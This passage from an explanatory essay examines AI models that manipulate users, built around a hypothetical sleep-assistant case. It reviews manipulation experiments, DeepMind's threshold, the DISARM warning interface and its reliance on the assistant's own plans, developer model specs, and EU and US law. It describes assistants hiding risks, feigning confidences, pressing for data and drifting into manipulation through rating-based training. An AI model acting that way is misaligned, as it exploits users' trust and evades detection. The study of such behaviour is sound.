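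To measure manipulative wording, the researchers had another language model search the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't.

The extra tactics made much less difference to what people believed or did. On public policy, both kinds of conversation changed more views than the cards, with no significant difference between them. On finance, the instructions to manipulate led more people to harden a view they already held, but not to switch sides or stake more of their bonus payment. The instructions made more people switch sides only on health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, although the researchers didn't correct these correlations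 for the number of tests they ran.

Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to measure a model's influence, as the weak results of detection software in *The Hidden Puppet Master* had already suggested. A count would also miss much of Maya's case. The joke about webcam tape in version E is close to social pressure, one of the eight tactics, but none of the eight covers replying warmly to a personal remark, or leaving out a risk, as in version B.

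Measuring the effect shows how far people moved but not how the model moved them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who moved, whether a trick or a good argument moved them. The honest explanation in version A might score as highly as the jokes in version E. Evaluators therefore need to know the model's methods as well as their effect. For version E they would also have to follow people for weeks, whereas each participant in these studies took part in a single session.

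The studies improve on earlier ones by asking people to act. Participants could sign a petition, or give up part of their payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement, and they believed these choices were real. People who had talked to the model were more likely to invest money than those who had read the cards, but they were no more likely to act on health. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A good result on one subject in one country is therefore not enough to approve a model for use everywhere.

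King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials so that others could repeat the studies. Other developers report their own tests. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assesses.

### A threshold set at severe harm

A test result matters more if the developer has decided in advance what to do about it. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm "at severe scale". The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change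 substantially.

If a model comes near the threshold, Google DeepMind assesses the danger and plans a response. Once a model has reached the threshold, the company's rules allow public release only after a safety case has been written and its own governance body has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rules also recommend protecting the model against theft.

No version of Maya's case would come close to meeting the threshold. Her lost privacy isn't harm at severe scale, and the threshold concerns misuse, in which somebody deliberately exploits a model's power to manipulate. Version E can arise from training on users' ratings, without any misuse. The framework now has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, which covers biological weapons and some other dangers but not manipulation.

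This is a reasonable limit for a document about the gravest risks, and Google says its other safety practices cover lesser ones. But outsiders have little say in how the company applies the threshold. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Accountability is similarly limited in much of the industry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary.

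### Warning people while they talk

A different approach is to help users notice what the assistant is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that does this, with 488 adults in the United States. Each participant picked a question they might ask a chatbot, such as one about managing money, and sent seven to ten messages to an assistant with a hidden, harmful aim.

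For 238 of them, chosen at random, the DISARM interface was activated after the assistant's third reply. It first showed a notice, which they could not skip, warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

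| Measure | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the assistant's aim, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Trust that the assistant had good intentions, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Increase in confidence in their own answer, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |

The reduction of 12 points, or 78%, is half a standard deviation, and it remained after the researchers accounted for differences between topics. In about 40% of their messages, participants with the interface carried on with the conversation without pushing back, and they challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who carried on more often tended to move further towards the assistant's aim, while those who more often disputed its advice or expressed disbelief tended to move less. This doesn't show that pushing back protected them, because people who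 were harder to persuade may also have been more likely to object.

The reduction may be smaller than it seems, since people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them can guess which answer the researchers expect. Every assistant in the trial was also manipulative, so the general warning was never wrong. We don't know how much the same tags would damage trust in an honest assistant.

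The larger problem is that the tags came from the assistant's own written plans. Before each reply, the assistant wrote down which tactic and which hidden aim it was going to use, and DISARM read this plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text of the replies alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. Even a much better detector could produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of replies were manipulative, a detector that caught 90% of those but also flagged 5% of honest replies would be wrong in about 85% of its warnings. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 manipulative ones and 495 honest ones.

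An operator who wanted to manipulate Maya would be very unlikely to publish the assistant's plans. If version E came from training on ratings, there might be no plan to read. In version B, the interface would have no phrase to highlight, because the assistant left out the risk. The interface would work best in version C, where the assistant's false confidence appears on the screen. In version F, it would flag jokes that Maya had asked for, though she could ignore the tags.

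### Asking outside the conversation

People in Zhan and colleagues' trial gave far less personal information to a web form than to a chatbot, although the trial didn't assign people to the form at random. This could lead companies that want data to ask for it in conversation, and designers who want to protect users to ask for it in a form.

Maya's assistant might be allowed to tell her that access to her calendar would help, but not to take her permission in the chat. She would give permission on a separate screen that the model didn't write and can't change. The screen would show the risks and benefits, who would receive the data and for how long, and "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size. A refusal would stand until she changed it herself. This would fix version B and stop the repeated prompts in D. It might weaken C, since people may feel less indebted to a settings page than to a confidant,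 but nobody has tested that. It would do little about E, because Maya would already be willing when she reached the screen.

Data minimisation, collecting only what a task requires, helps her more in version E. The assistant needs only the time of her first appointment, not her whole calendar, to advise her on when to go to bed. Her phone could work out when she sent her last message each night and pass on only the hour, so her friend's account of the divorce would never leave the device. These limits protect her even after she has stopped caring about privacy.

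They also reduce what an assistant gains by changing her. In the numerical version of the case, plain service was worth 2 points a day and data-based service was worth 5 to relaxed Maya, so pressing her produced a net gain from the fourth day. Suppose that a service using only those two times is worth 4.5 points a day to her in either state of mind, and that guarded Maya accepts it. Pressing her for the rest of the data then produces a net gain only from the nineteenth day. If the limited service is worth as much to her as the full one, pressing her never produces a net gain.

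Minimisation, however, makes it harder to investigate what an assistant has done. Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the logs needed to trace an AI agent's errors can themselves become a form of surveillance. A regulator who wanted to know how Maya's attitude had changed would need weeks of her conversations. The experts suggest layered records, with restricted access to the sensitive parts and different storage periods for routine data and evidence. A company could, for example, count how often its assistant asked for data and how often users refused, without storing what they said. Those counts would be enough to detect version D but not version E.

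Labels on advertisements protect against a narrower danger. If a mattress advertisement appears below a reply about back pain, Maya can learn from the label that somebody paid for the space, but not whether the operator profited from the preceding half-hour of conversation or from the personal details she gave.

### The rules developers write for their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in December 2025, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and emphasising them selectively. This would rule out version B if the assistant left out the risks to serve an aim of its own. The assistant must also not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

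Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or would otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's idea that fear is acceptable when there is something to fear. The constitution also gives Claude a test, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing her. Version E fails this test if the model notices what it is doing. But a model that makes a joke tonight because similar jokes earned good ratings may pass, since it may have nothing it would hesitate to disclose.

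The documents differ most clearly over operators, the businesses that build products on these models. Anthropic lets operators restrict and customise Claude, but they "cannot actively turn Claude against user interests". Claude is supposed to refuse to manipulate users against their interests or to help with illegal data collection, whatever the operator says. OpenAI instead ranks instructions, with its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Its rule about an agenda "of its own" may not cover an agenda that belongs to the developer. OpenAI's general principles rule out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, but a sleep app that tells the assistant to mention only the benefits of sharing might not be covered by either rule.

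The two companies are closer on paternalism. Both want the model to respect users' choices without lecturing them, and both worry about users becoming dependent on it. OpenAI tells its assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. This is a test of meta-preferences, and Ashton and Franklin conceded that an assistant could pass such a test by first changing what the user endorses.

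A published rule states how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied likewise came from models that Anthropic had trained on written principles. Rules can conflict with training that also rewards users' approval, and Williams and colleagues' attempts at filtering show that a rule may only move the problem elsewhere.

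Publication still has some value, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what its model does.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a specific ban on manipulative AI. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It forbids companies to market or use an AI system when all of the following are true:

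- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that a person can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- **Material distortion.** The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **A different decision.** They consequently decide something that they wouldn't otherwise have decided.
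- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them, to somebody else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets each element of the ban. Under these guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned it better human feedback. The word "purposefully" therefore need not exclude version E, which nobody planned. This reading avoids the debate about whether manipulation requires an intention. The guidelines exclude from the ban lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

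The second element is harder to establish in version E, because its wording suits influence on beliefs better than influence on preferences. An assistant that hides risks, as in version B, plainly makes an informed decision harder. But by the end of version E, Maya knows the risks and has stopped minding them, so a lawyer for the company could argue that her ability to make an informed decision was never impaired.

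Harm is the hardest condition to meet. Under the guidelines, it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the assessment depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the person is. Encouraging a depressed user to harm himself would easily meet this standard. Maya shares some private data and may sleep better, so she has probably not suffered significant harm in any version unless the data are leaked or misused.

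Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold for harm in their experiments. They point out that causing volunteers significant harm would be unethical, and that slight harm to many people may add up to a large harm to society.

A regulator would also have to work out which company is responsible. Jenkins and colleagues explain that one agent may combine a model, a memory system and add-ons from different suppliers. The Act gives duties to providers, deployers and others, but these roles don't clearly match the companies that supply an agent's parts.

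### European rules on consent and unfair selling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require anyone to show significant harm. If a company relies on consent to use personal data, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent isn't free if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse without being made worse off. Regulators must look closely at any service that requires people to consent to data use the service doesn't need. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

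In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so the default in version D wouldn't either. It is less certain whether the repeated prompts would invalidate consent. European data protection authorities list continuous prompting as a deceptive design pattern in their guidance on social media, because it wears people down. However, consent isn't the only legal basis for using data, and a company may instead claim that it needs the data to provide the service.

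A 2005 EU consumer law also bans unfair commercial practices. The ban covers misleading statements and omissions, harassment and undue influence if they are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she wouldn't otherwise take. Nobody has to prove that she lost anything significant. The table gives the likely result for Maya, assuming the company relies on her consent.

| Version | AI Act ban | GDPR consent | Unfair commercial practices |
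|---|---|---|---|
| B: mentions only the benefits | Deceptive, but probably too little harm | Invalid, because she wasn't informed | Misleading omission |
| C: false confidences | Deceptive, but probably too little harm | Doubtful | Misleading, if the confidences affected her decision |
| D: default and repeated prompts | Perhaps manipulative, but probably too little harm | The default is invalid, and her final "yes" is doubtful | Possibly aggressive |
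| E: weeks of small remarks | Probably too little harm, and she is still informed | Appears valid when she gives it | Unclear |

E looks valid under the GDPR because the rules on consent mainly concern the request. Maya has the facts when she offers her data, and she could withhold it without losing the service. The usual checks would not prompt a regulator to examine the six weeks before her offer.

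The European Commission plans to strengthen consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. Its October 2024 review of existing rules found problems with deceptive design, addictive features and personalised targeting, and estimated that consumers lose at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Companies won't have to follow it unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

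### American law on companions and deceptive design

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Deception requires a misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers. Version B would meet that test, and so could a company that published a rule against manipulation and secretly instructed its model to break it. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

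The FTC has used these powers against deceptive design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard. That month, the agency also ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The order began a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

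California has gone further on both subjects. Its companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards that come at unpredictable intervals to keep people talking, but legislators removed that restriction. The law does little to protect an adult such as Maya, who knows that her assistant is an AI, from any of the six versions.

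California's privacy law is more useful to her. Agreement that a company obtains through a "dark pattern" doesn't count as consent, and the law defines a dark pattern as any user interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The definition doesn't require intent or harm. Version D fits it well, but it's less obvious whether a friendly conversation over six weeks counts as a user interface.

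### Harm too small to ban

Suppose an assistant gets ten million people to share location records that each would once have paid €3 a year to keep private. Together they lose €30 million a year, but no individual suffers significant harm. Article 5 of the AI Act refers to harm to a group, and the Act's introduction mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could try to add the losses together. The Act doesn't settle whether small losses to many separate people qualify. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, however, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury.

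Adding up the losses doesn't help if the users no longer regard them as losses. Relaxed Maya wouldn't pay €3, or anything, for the privacy she gave up. She is unlikely to complain, and a court that measured the harm by her present preferences would find none. Any harm threshold therefore depends on whether harm is measured by the preferences users had before the assistant changed them or by the ones they have now.

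Defenders of a high threshold usually argue that a wider ban would catch ordinary persuasion. Charities print photographs of hungry children, and coaches flatter nervous beginners. Both appeal partly to feeling and lead some people to do things they wouldn't otherwise have done. If all such influence risked a €35 million fine, regulators would have to choose which of millions of cases to pursue, and cautious developers might stop their assistants from encouraging a smoker to quit.

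This is a good argument against deleting the words "significant harm" from Article 5, but a weaker one against narrower rules with milder consequences. Consent law works without a harm threshold partly because the first consequence is modest. The company can't rely on the permission and may have to ask again. Legislators could extend this approach to version E. If a company had evidence that its assistant was making users more willing to share data, it would have to tell them so, ask again on a neutral screen, and delete the data of those who said no. The rule would not affect the charity or the coach.

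Lawmakers could also require large developers to check for such changes by comparing users of a new version with users of the old one over several months. This wouldn't depend on a legal definition of manipulation or proof that any particular person was harmed. Counts of the permissions users granted and refused might be enough, without any record of what they said.

Consent rules protect people less when the assistant changes what they buy. Suppose it had spent those six weeks making Maya want an expensive mattress. EU law generally lets buyers return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and in 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that this applies even to a mattress whose protective film the buyer has removed. But if the assistant had succeeded, Maya wouldn't use this right, because she would want to keep the mattress.
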